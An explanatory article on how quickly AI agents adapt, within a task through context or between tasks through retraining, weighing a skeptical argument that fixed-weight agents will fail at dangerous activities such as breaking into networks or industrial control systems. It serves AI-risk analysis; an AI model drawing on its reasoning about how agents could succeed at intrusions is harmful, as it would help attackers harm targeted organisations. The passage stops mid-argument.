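# Adaptation latency: retraining AI models between tasks and learning within a task

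## Two speeds of learning in a deployed AI agent

Adaptation latency is the time from the first evidence that an AI agent's behaviour should change to the first action that reflects it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly issuing a command or sending a message, reading the result and choosing its next step. Most agents in use today have two very different adaptation latencies. An agent can change its next step within seconds in response to what it has just read. Changing the model itself usually takes months, because the developer has to train and release another version. Some skeptics of AI danger argue that agents therefore can't succeed at dangerous activities in unfamiliar surroundings, since learning within a task is too weak and retraining is too slow.

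### Weights, context, harness and task

A language model is a large network of artificial neurons, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one neuron influences another. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news site on AI, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. They normally don't change after release, even when a user tells a chatbot that it did well. When a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, its software has saved some text in a separate database and added it to the model's input.

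The context is the text and other input that the model can read at a given moment, such as its instructions, any documents, the results of its commands so far and its own earlier notes. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5*, a comparison from November 2026, gives a size limit of one million tokens (words or parts of words) for Anthropic's larger Claude models, or roughly a dozen novels. An agent that works for days can still fill it. The standard remedy, described in Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), is to replace the older material with a summary, after which the agent can no longer see whatever the summary omits.

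The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and stores its notes. Changing the harness requires no training, and some agents revise parts of it themselves. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines agents that revise their harness based on how their tasks turned out, while the weights stay frozen.

A task, or episode, is one continuous attempt at a goal, from the first action to success, failure or interruption. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of turns, each with some reasoning, an action and an observation of the result. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to save a file in a directory that has become read-only. The agent's weights contain no information about that change, but the error message does, and once the message is in the context it can affect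 the next action. Within-task learning is a change in an agent's behavior during a task because of something it encountered in that task.

### Why developers freeze the weights

In principle, a developer could let every experience adjust the weights. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads its knowledge across the same weights, so training on something new overwrites part of what it learned before, and the loss can be sudden and nearly complete. Researchers first saw this effect in toy models more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it persists in large language models, with some evidence that larger ones forget more.

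Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material in with the new, which makes each update more expensive. Transformer overstates the requirement when it says that an update means retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material, since the same article lists this mixing among the workarounds that companies use. Baseten attributes the expense to a model's breadth. It argues that developers can freely update a model that handles only insurance claims, while each update to a general model may break some unrelated skill. Baseten builds infrastructure for running specialised models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that general models cannot escape the problem. The mechanism is still plausible, because more skills depend on the same weights in a general model.

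Developers have another reason to keep a model's weights fixed after release, because the results of pre-release tests apply only to the weights they tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that if a model keeps learning after deployment, the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Users could also tamper with the model by giving it enough hostile feedback to make it racist, and even well-meant feedback could gradually weaken its original training.

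Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) partly avoids these problems by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works well for amending a recipe but poorly for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

### The parts of the delay

Within a task, the delay consists of noticing that something has changed, diagnosing what it is, and revising the plan. Singh and colleagues take this division from earlier research on agents in changing environments. In the example of the read-only directory, the first failed attempt to save the file supplies the evidence. The agent notices the problem when it stops treating the error as a passing fault, diagnoses it by checking the directory's permissions, and revises its plan by restoring write access. If the evidence appears in the result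 of turn *t* and the first action that reflects it comes in turn *t* + *k*, the latency is *k* turns, with a minimum of one. An agent that repeats the failed command five times before investigating adds five turns to the time it takes to notice the problem.

Retraining latency includes the time needed to collect data that contain the lesson, train on them, test the result and release it. In fleet retraining, the data come from many deployed copies, and all copies then receive the new weights. The schedule adds a further delay, because evidence that appears just after one collection closes must wait for the next. If a developer closes a collection every *T* days and releases the resulting model *L* days after each close, the latency is between *L* and *L* + *T* days.

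"Adaptation latency" is a convenient label for this quantity, but it has no settled technical definition. The nearest established phrase is "adaptation tactic latency", which comes from engineers who build software that reconfigures itself. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes it as the interval between triggering a change and observing its effects. *Addressing Tactic Volatility in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) has almost the same definition and gives the start-up time of a virtual machine as an example. Both definitions exclude the time the system takes to notice the problem, which could be the longest part for an agent in an unfamiliar environment. *Adaptive Security and Trust Management for Autonomous Messaging Systems* (2022) includes that time, along with the time the software needs to reach a decision. Other fields have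 similar terms. *Self Organizing Classifiers* (2018) defines an "adaptation's time" for learning systems in general, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares adaptation times measured in generations of an evolving population.

### How long each route takes

The pace of learning from context depends on how fast the model writes and how fast the environment returns results. Journal du Net lists speeds of 107 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5.5 and 111 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those rates, a turn with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and commands takes about nine seconds. If an agent needs ten such turns to get from the first error to a new plan, they take about a minute and a half, plus the running time of its commands. If each command starts an hour-long experiment, the model's speed hardly affects the total time.

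Saved notes let an agent use lessons from one task in later ones. The system in *MetaClaw* (2026) writes a short instruction after each failed attempt and immediately adds it to the model's prompt, so the agent can use it on the next task. The paper also tested a fuller version that changes the model's weights as well, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a slower process that took a five-day run.

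Researchers have also found ways to change weights at the moment of use. The older method is context distillation, which trains a model to answer questions without a document as it would answer them with the document in its context. For a document *c*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, it looks for new weights θ′ that minimise

KL( p(*y* | *x*, *c*; θ) ‖ p(*y* | *x*; θ′) )

where θ stands for the original weights and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training has to run afresh for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to replace that process with a single step: it processes the document and puts out a LoRA adapter, which sits on top of the frozen model. On one set of questions about long documents this took 0.2 seconds in the faster of two modes, and the model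 then reached 86% of the score it gets with the document in its context. Distillation with 25 practice questions took 465 seconds on average and reached 75%. In another test, distillation with 100 practice questions needed more than ten minutes per document.

These times are impressive, but they cover only the last part of an agent's delay, after someone or some earlier step has found the information and written it down. The experiments also used a small model, with about two billion parameters, and mostly tested recall of facts. When Charakorn and colleagues put the question into the adapter and left the document in the context, the model's answers still contained much of the right content, but with so much extra text that precision fell from 0.72 in the normal arrangement to 0.04. It is still unknown whether an adapter made in a fraction of a second can change how an agent acts over a long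 task.

The shortest published interval for retraining on live product data comes from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that they can release an improved version of their Composer model "as often as every five hours". Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. The five hours include collecting user reactions, training, testing and release. This is a best case, and it applies to lessons drawn from many users together. Because the training signal is noisy, each round uses billions of tokens, and one user's unusual failure will probably have no visible effect on the next version. Collection may also slow down as agents take on longer jobs. When the account was written, Cursor's users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expected people to check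 on agents working in the background only every few hours.

A new frontier model, meaning one of a developer's most capable, takes much longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 24 July, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, 60 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), 69 days after 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, 75 days later.

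The gap between two releases is a poor measure of adaptation latency. OpenAI lists release dates of 22 September for GPT-6 Sol and 29 September for GPT-6.1 Sol, and most of the work on the second model had probably begun before anyone outside the company used the first. Knowledge cut-offs, the dates at which a model's training text ends, suggest longer delays. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives June 2026 as the cut-off for Fable 5.2, which was therefore released between 132 and 161 days later. If cut-offs are 69 days apart, as releases are, a lesson from the field would take between 132 and 230 days to reach a new model. This estimate is rough because developers can add newer material late in training, and a fix for a problem they have singled out may reach the next version sooner. Delays can also grow. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported at the end of November that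 the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January 2027.

| Route | Typical delay | Source and date | What the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | About 9 seconds for a turn of 1,000 tokens; minutes for several turns | Journal du Net, November 2026 (writing speeds) | One copy, during one task |
| Saved notes | The next task or session | *MetaClaw*, March 2026 | Copies whose harness loads the notes |
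| Weight update at the time of use | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds with Doc-to-LoRA; 9 seconds to over 10 minutes with context distillation | Charakorn and colleagues, February 2026 | Copies that load the adapter |
| Frequent reinforcement learning on live product data | About 5 hours at best | Jackson and colleagues, March 2026 | All copies that run the new version |
| New frontier model | 60 to 75 days between releases; 132 to 161 days from cut-off to release for Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, September 2026; Rojas and TecAdmin, November 2026 | All copies that move to the new model |

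Context is one of the fastest routes, but it reaches the fewest copies of an agent. If one copy works out that a directory is read-only, a thousand other copies on the same job don't benefit unless a harness passes the finding on. Notes and adapters can spread a lesson to any copy that loads them. Retraining has the widest reach, but even a new frontier model does not replace the old one everywhere on the day of its release. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, so an agent whose owner leaves it on that model could still be running on weights from November 2026 a year later.

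## The argument that retraining comes too late

The skeptical argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous activities put an agent in environments or against opponents its training did not cover.
2. Success there requires learning during the task.
3. Agents with fixed weights learn too little during a task.
4. Retraining delivers its lessons too late to make up for that.

The conclusion is that agents with fixed weights will fail at dangerous activities.

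### Why the conclusion needs all four premises

Suppose someone tells an agent to break into a company's network. If the company runs common software with a flaw that the agent met many times in training, premise 1 is false for this network, and the agent can get in with skills it already has. If the network is unfamiliar but the usual methods still work, premise 2 is false, because the agent doesn't need to learn anything new. If the usual methods fail and the agent works out from the error messages what to do instead, premise 3 is false. If the agent gives up but a newer model gets in a few months later, while the network is still vulnerable, premise 4 is false. A single false premise is enough for the attack to succeed.

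The last three premises are also matters of degree. Let *n* be the amount of learning that a task demands, *w* the amount that the agent can do during the task, and *r* the amount that retraining supplies before the opportunity closes. The agent fails when

*w* + *r* < *n*

Nobody has a common unit for these quantities, so the inequality only helps to organize the argument. It does show that comparing agents with people can't settle whether premise 3 is true, because an agent may learn far less during a task than a person would and still learn enough if the task requires little learning.

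The conclusion is also very general. Suppose that premise 1 held for 80% of dangerous activities, and that each later premise held for 80% of the activities that remained. All four would then hold for only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of dangerous activities, and the argument would give no reason to expect failure in the other 59%.

### Where the premises come from

Most of the material for this argument comes from a debate about whether AI can replace workers, which centers on continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after release without losing old ones. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, started much of the debate with a June 2025 essay for his podcast (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He wrote that a language model may start a job better than the average person but doesn't improve with practice as a person would. He compared this to a saxophone lesson in which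 each student gets one attempt, then leaves written advice for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However good the advice becomes, no student will play well on the first try.

Patel's own experience with the models is less clear-cut. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he rewrote them. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He also found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked hard for, because the summary of their earlier work left out the reason for it. The essay example is evidence against premise 3, since the model learned during the task. Patel's complaint is mainly about what happens between tasks. That matters a great deal to an employer, but much less to someone who needs an agent to succeed once, provided the task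 fits in the agent's context.

His later writing adds support for premises 1 and 2. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher answered that a developer could easily train a model to do it. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such small task. People do a hundred of them a day, he says, and the list changes daily. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, developers are wasting the money they now spend teaching them to use browsers and spreadsheets, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge work, is not close.

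The dilemma is much weaker when applied to danger. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models in advance on common tools such as browsers and terminals. A terminal, where a user types commands directly to a computer, is also the main tool for breaking into one. An agent that can't replace a biologist may therefore still have most of the skills that some attacks require.

The broadest version of premise 3 comes from cognitive science. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that human experts have to rebuild them when they don't suit their surroundings. The paper also supports premise 1. A larger training set can't remove the mismatch with real-world data, because those data keep changing and always contain rare cases that the training set missed. But Dupoux and colleagues count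 only lasting changes to the model as learning. By that definition, premise 3 is true of every agent with fixed weights, including one that reads an error message and changes its plan. Such an agent has learned in the sense that matters for whether an attack succeeds, so the paper's definition can't show that the attack will fail.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and rejects the separation of training from use. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it can only be approximate and must keep being updated. They have a stake in the matter, because they founded a company,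 Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. If the hypothesis is right, every agent will probably meet things its training did not cover. It doesn't follow that every task requires learning, because a rough picture of the world is good enough for many purposes.

The most vivid support for Premise 4 comes from games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. One skeptic compared this with a hypothetical professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of practice. Even with this greatly exaggerated amount of practice, the human would have learned more than 2,500 times faster. The skeptic would favor the AI in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but the human in a best-of-100 match over a month, because the human could study AlphaStar's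 habits while AlphaStar stayed the same.

The ratio of 2,500 measures how much experience it takes to train weights, not how quickly a language model can change its behavior in response to its context, which is the subject of premise 3. In June 2026, Patel gave the optimists' answer to such comparisons in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Training a model may take a million times as much experience as a person needs, but developers train it once and then use it in billions of sessions. On this view, what matters is how efficiently a model learns within a session.

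The undated post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* gives a different reason for premise 4, which would hold even if retraining were cheap. In its example, Anthropic collects records of successful coding sessions, trains on them and releases a new model every month. This would improve the model's "world model", its general knowledge of how things work, but would not supply the "world state", the facts of the model's particular situation, which exist only in its working memory of its context. In an attack on a network, the world model includes how companies usually set up their servers, and the world state includes which passwords this company changed yesterday. The post is right that monthly training can't supply the world state, but an agent can often get it by looking, so the distinction doesn't show that the attack would fail.

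### From jobs to danger

These writers discuss general intelligence, jobs or the design of better learning systems, and none of them concludes that agents with fixed weights are safe. The conclusion about dangerous activities is an extension of what they say. In his June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that it still makes sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, although he gave only even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

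When people in this debate do discuss safety, they usually worry about what will happen once models can keep learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel made the same point as Choi about outdated safety tests, and he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single test before release. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) and the post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raise a similar problem for alignment methods that assume fixed weights. These concerns don't support the skeptical argument, but they are compatible with it, since a person could believe both that agents with fixed weights are harmless and that agents that keep learning would be dangerous.

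Evidence about how AI performs in jobs is also an imperfect guide to how it would perform in attacks. Patel's test for learning on the job is whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. An employer needs this competence across many small tasks, including those that are hard for the agent. An attacker can often choose the target and may need to succeed only once, which makes some dangerous activities easier than a job. Others are harder because a defender is trying to stop the agent, whereas an employer wants it to succeed.

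### Two readings of premise 4

Premise 4 is that retraining comes too late to make up for weak learning during the task. This can mean either that retraining cannot help with the current task (the *same-task* reading) or that it cannot make the next model better at learning during a task (the *next-model* reading).

The same-task reading is nearly true by definition. If the weights stay fixed throughout a task, they can't incorporate anything learned from it before it ends. The exceptions are tasks that last longer than a training cycle. Cursor's best case of five hours between versions would allow several updates during a week-long task, if the agent's operator switched to each new version and kept the agent's notes. Patel expects that developers may one day update their main models daily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote in a comment on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast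 essay that in the forecast, developers add a round of training every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work.

Cost is another obstacle to updating the weights during a task. The chips that run a large model work efficiently only when many requests use the same weights at once. In his August 2026 predictions, Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 simultaneous requests. He estimates that giving one person a private version of a model's full weights might make it 100 or more times less efficient to run. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, therefore expects developers to begin with small adapters, which let many users share the main model. He makes an exception for a swarm of agents working on the same problem for the same user, which could share weights that change during the work. He considers this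 a niche use, but a large attack on a single target would fit the description.

The argument needs the next-model reading, which is an empirical claim, because without it the skeptical conclusion could stop being true when the next model is released. Let *w*ₖ be the amount that the *k*-th version of a model can learn during a task. The same-task reading implies that *r* is close to zero, so version *k* fails whenever *w*ₖ < *n*, but it doesn't imply that version *k* + 1 will fail. If training on past failures makes each version a better learner than the last, *w*ₖ may eventually exceed *n*, and an agent with fixed weights will then succeed at a task that earlier versions failed.

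The agent from the previous section couldn't save a file because the directory had become read-only, and retraining would come too late to help with that attempt. But a developer can train the next version on thousands of tasks in which something breaks without warning, and reward it for finding out what happened. The new version wouldn't know in advance which directory will be read-only, but it might be much quicker to check.

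The history of language models is evidence that training can have this effect. Early models could do little with examples in their context, and Transformer credits GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with the first demonstration that a language model could learn from text alone. GPT-3 gained this ability through training and used it with its weights fixed. Presenting the optimists' case in June 2026, Patel wrote that efficiency within a session has "clearly been improving" as developers do more reinforcement learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models also make better use of saved notes. In its example, Claude ignores a note about an apple when it is irrelevant, while Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. These are impressions from daily use, and they don't show how much of the improvement would survive in a truly unfamiliar environment.

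The improvement may not continue far enough. In the June 2026 essay, Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether training on tasks that a computer can check will produce a general ability to learn. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also expects trouble in domains such as elections and court cases, which a developer can't replay thousands of times. Steven Byrnes objects more fundamentally, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, that some correct ideas lie outside anything the model can consider, however long its context.

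Dupoux and colleagues have a low opinion of current models, but they propose a design that depends on the next-model reading being false. The design would have two levels, which they compare to evolution and childhood. In the inner level, an agent learns from its surroundings during a simulated life. In the outer level, a slow process adjusts how agents begin life and the rules by which they learn. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, the outer process would run through millions of such lives and favor agents that learn quickly in unpredictable environments. The analogy with today's agents is incomplete, because the agents in this design would also change their weights during life. But the proposal assumes that slow training can produce fast learners, as evolution did when it produced humans.

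### Is human-like learning necessary?

The most direct replies to Patel deny that AI has to learn as people do. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning in Patel's sense "actually doesn't matter" for the course of AI progress. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he predicts that larger systems will come to behave in a way "indistinguishable from how humans do it". This is a prediction about *w*, that fixed weights will suffice given enough context and computing power. Lambert gives little reason to think that scaling will close the gap in every domain. He also doesn't want continual learning to succeed as a consumer product, because he thinks companies would use it to build feedback loops like those of social media.

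The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more modest claim, that language models would transform the economy even if they never got much better than they were in mid-2025. He also thinks the saxophone analogy leaves out most of what a user can do. The user can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as necessary, with notes that run to millions of tokens and include programs. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write software that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The language model wouldn't have learned to play, but the whole system would produce the music. This is a good answer for skills that can be turned into code, as many of those used in a cyberattack can, but it is less convincing for skills that are hard to write down in any form, such as judging a stranger's mood.

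In a comment on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it, including its rough date of 2032, but not with the claim that reinforcement learning is unlike the way people learn. He suggested that people mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and then adjust. A model could do the same, though currently less well, because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Greenblatt regarded these as differences of degree and said that AI was improving at both. The public evidence that models were learning more from each example was weak at the time. When a reader asked for some, the answer relied largely on companies' incentives to improve their methods and on the trend in an earlier stage of training.

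Greenblatt also doubts that weak learning usually holds agents back. In mid-2025 they could not match what a human programmer does in three hours, which he attributed mainly to confusion and poor performance as agents. If he is right, an agent's failure in an unfamiliar environment is not by itself evidence for premise 3, because the agent might have failed in a familiar one too. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Developers would achieve this by other means, such as building many practice environments and training one model on far more experience than any person could have. That forecast may be wrong, but it coherently describes a very capable and potentially dangerous system that still learns poorly by human standards.

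Nesov separates two abilities that people often call continual learning. One is long memory, a nearly unlimited context with little loss of quality, which he thought likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The other is the ability to develop deep skill at the obscure things a particular job requires, which would solve the "first day on the job" problem. He thinks this would take reinforcement learning aimed at those things. In his view, broader training before release would make models better rounded, but would help with the first-day problem only by making them better at learning from context in general.

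The distinction matters for premise 3 because different dangerous activities require different abilities. In a month-long intrusion into an ordinary office network, an agent may mostly need to remember which accounts it has tried and which machines it has reached, and a long memory would be enough. If the same agent had to take over an industrial control system that appears nowhere in its training, remembering every failed command would not be enough. It would have to form a theory of how the system works from those failures and test it, using only its context.

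## How an agent with fixed weights can learn during a task

An agent can form and test a theory using only its context, at least in principle, because its weights alone don't determine what it does. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. A policy can take in the whole history of a task:

*a*ₜ = π_θ(*h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*x*₀, *a*₀, *r*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

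Here *x* is an observation, *a* is an action, *r* is a reward and θ is the weights. The function π_θ is the same at every step, but the history grows. An agent may respond differently to an error message the second time it appears because the history now includes the first occurrence. For a language model, the history is whatever the harness keeps in the context.

### Two levers and a fixed rule

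Suppose a machine has two levers. One pays out a coin on 75% of pulls and the other on 25%, but the player doesn't know which is which and has only ten pulls. The player follows a fixed rule based on a score *d*, which starts at zero. The player adds one after any result that favors the left lever (a coin from the left or no coin from the right) and subtracts one after any result that favors the right. The player pulls the left lever when the score is positive and the right when it is negative, and chooses at random when it is zero.

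The score is a belief in disguise. Each result is three times as likely to point to the better lever as to the worse one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the left lever is better is

3ᵈ / (1 + 3ᵈ)

This gives 75% for a score of one, 90% for two and 96% for three. If the left lever pays on the first pull, the belief rises from 50% to 75%. If it fails on the second pull, the belief falls back to 50% and the player picks at random again.

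| Pull | Chance of choosing the better lever | Expected coins from this pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.73 |

Over ten pulls, the rule earns about 6.6 coins on average. Random play earns 5, and a player who knew the better lever from the start would earn 7.5, so the rule achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain over random play. Only the score changes during the ten pulls; the rule stays the same.

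The rule also assumes that one lever is good exactly when the other is bad. Suppose instead that the left lever pays 40% of the time and the right 10%. The left is still much better, but it fails more often than it pays, and the rule counts each failure as evidence for the right, so the score keeps drifting back toward zero. In the long run the player chooses the left lever on 80% of pulls. More evidence can't raise that share, because the rule can't represent two levers that are both poor.

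### How slow training produces a fast learner

A person wrote the lever rule, but training can also find such rules, as *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed. Both papers used recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers called an internal state from one step to the next. The network receives its last action and the resulting reward as input, so its internal state can serve the same purpose as the score.

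Training begins by drawing a problem *m* at random from a large family *D* and clearing the internal state. The network then acts for a fixed number of steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. Then the process starts again with another problem. Over many problems, training looks for the weights that maximize

E[ *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*_T ], averaged over problems *m* drawn from *D*

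The network isn't told which lever is better. If it is the left one in half the problems, always pulling left earns no more on average than pulling at random. Training can raise the average reward only by finding weights that make later pulls depend on earlier results. Because the total reward includes later pulls, an early pull that earns little can still be worthwhile if it reveals a lot. Training therefore favors networks that explore first and then adjust, although nobody programmed them to do either. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

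Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-lever games of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on new games. The network beat two standard methods and scored slightly below the Gittins index, which gives the best possible play in this kind of game. These results come from the best five of 100 training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. Without its rewards as input, the network did no better than chance, which shows that it was using the results of its own pulls.

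Another experiment shows how exploration can emerge. The network had five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever paid 5. Trying the first ten one by one until the best turns up, then pulling only that one, earns 11 on average over the five pulls. Pulling the eleventh lever first and then the best one four times earns about 20.6 on average. The trained network used this second strategy, giving up some reward on its first pull to find out which lever paid 5.

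Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment from the 1940s in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. With practice, the monkeys needed to see the result of only one choice between a new pair to choose correctly from then on. The network learned to do the same with pairs of photographs it had never seen. Even with the best settings, though, only 43% of training runs reached top performance.

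Duan and colleagues' results show the limits of such learning more clearly. With five levers and ten pulls, their network earned an average of 6.7, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for an approximation of the Gittins index. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins approximation earned 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins approximation's choices, and it performed as well as the approximation on new problems. The network was therefore capable of better play, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

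They also placed an agent in small mazes and let it make two attempts at each. The agent kept its internal state between attempts. Its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. In mazes larger than any in its training, the averages were 180 and 152. When the researchers allowed up to five attempts, the routes in the small mazes became slightly longer after the second. Training had rewarded the agent for improving only once.

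A learned rule can also contain a wrong assumption, like the one in the lever example. Wang and colleagues trained networks on levers whose payoffs were linked. On levers with independent payoffs, these networks did worse than a network trained on independent levers. However, networks trained on games with a moderate difference between the levers also did well on games with a small difference. Meta-learning thus produces a learner suited to a family of problems, with some ability to handle similar ones.

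### The ideal learner

Theorists have a standard description of what such a network approximates, the Bayes-adaptive decision problem. The agent treats its own belief about the unknown problem as part of its situation. If *b*(*m*) is the probability it gives to problem *m*, then after taking action *a* in situation *x* and observing a reward *r* and a new situation *x*′, its new belief is

*b*′(*m*) ∝ *b*(*m*) · P(*x*′, *r* | *x*, *a*, *m*)

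The best policy then satisfies

*V*(*x*, *b*) = max over *a* of E[ *r* + *V*(*x*′, *b*′) ]

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Because the future belief *b*′ appears on the right-hand side, the equation automatically counts the value of information. It makes the eleventh lever the best first pull, for instance. The idea goes back at least to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960, according to Duan and colleagues, that one can compute the solution in principle but seldom in practice.

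Meta-learning avoids computing the Bayes-optimal policy directly. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network trained to the optimum mimics that policy without further changes to its weights. Real training often stops short of the optimum. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) review a method called VariBAD, which gives the agent an explicit estimate of its own uncertainty. In a simple grid world, VariBAD came within 14% of ideal play even on its worst task, but nobody has shown that it is close to ideal in more complicated settings. On one set of simulated robot tasks, its success rate varied between 50% and 80%.

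Even a perfect Bayes-adaptive agent is ideal only for the family of problems in its starting belief. If that belief gives the true problem *m* a probability *b*(*m*) of zero, the update rule will always keep it at zero.

### From levers to robots and games

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method, applied this kind of fast learning to physical walking robots. It trains a controller in simulation under many combinations of friction, load and terrain, and a second network to infer the current conditions from the robot's last few movements. The weights of both networks stayed fixed on the real robot, yet its gait adjusted within a fraction of a second when the ground or the load changed.

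*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that acts in a simulated 3D world of colored objects with rules that may be partly hidden. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a new object appear, and the agent may have to discover this by trying. The team trained AdA for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, concentrating on those that were neither too easy nor too hard. AdA got one to six tries at each task, with each try lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between tries.

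With its weights frozen, AdA improved over repeated tries on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Unlike the maze agent of 2016, it kept improving past the number of tries used in training, even when given more than twice as many (13). On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose at least as steeply as those of human players, although the players complained of lag that may have lowered their scores. A larger and more varied pool of training tasks made the agent better at new ones, and larger networks gained more from extra tries. Both findings support the view that retraining can make the next model a better learner.

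AdA also failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one, it had to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in its training world. Most of the tasks it solved involved new rules of a familiar kind, such as which objects combine and what they turn into. Tool use may have required a kind of idea that it had no reason to develop during training.

Language models acquire similar abilities less directly. Their training text contains many documents whose early pages help predict the later ones, and reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for using information from earlier in the task. Researchers don't yet know how far this kind of learning can go.

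### Why new concepts might need new weights

The most detailed case for a strict limit comes from Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, who set it out in March 2026. He distinguishes information from knowledge. Information includes what has happened so far in a task, and notes can preserve it. Knowledge includes new ways of thinking about the world, such as those a 15-year-old acquires over 20 years of becoming an expert. Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace those 20 years. His argument, partly from the post and partly from the discussion under it, runs as follows:

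1. The concepts of a new field build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding what multiplication by a matrix does.
2. A student who spends months on the field changes the connections in her brain, so she can later read a page that once meant nothing to her.
3. A language model computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer builds on the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of thought can follow one another in a pass.
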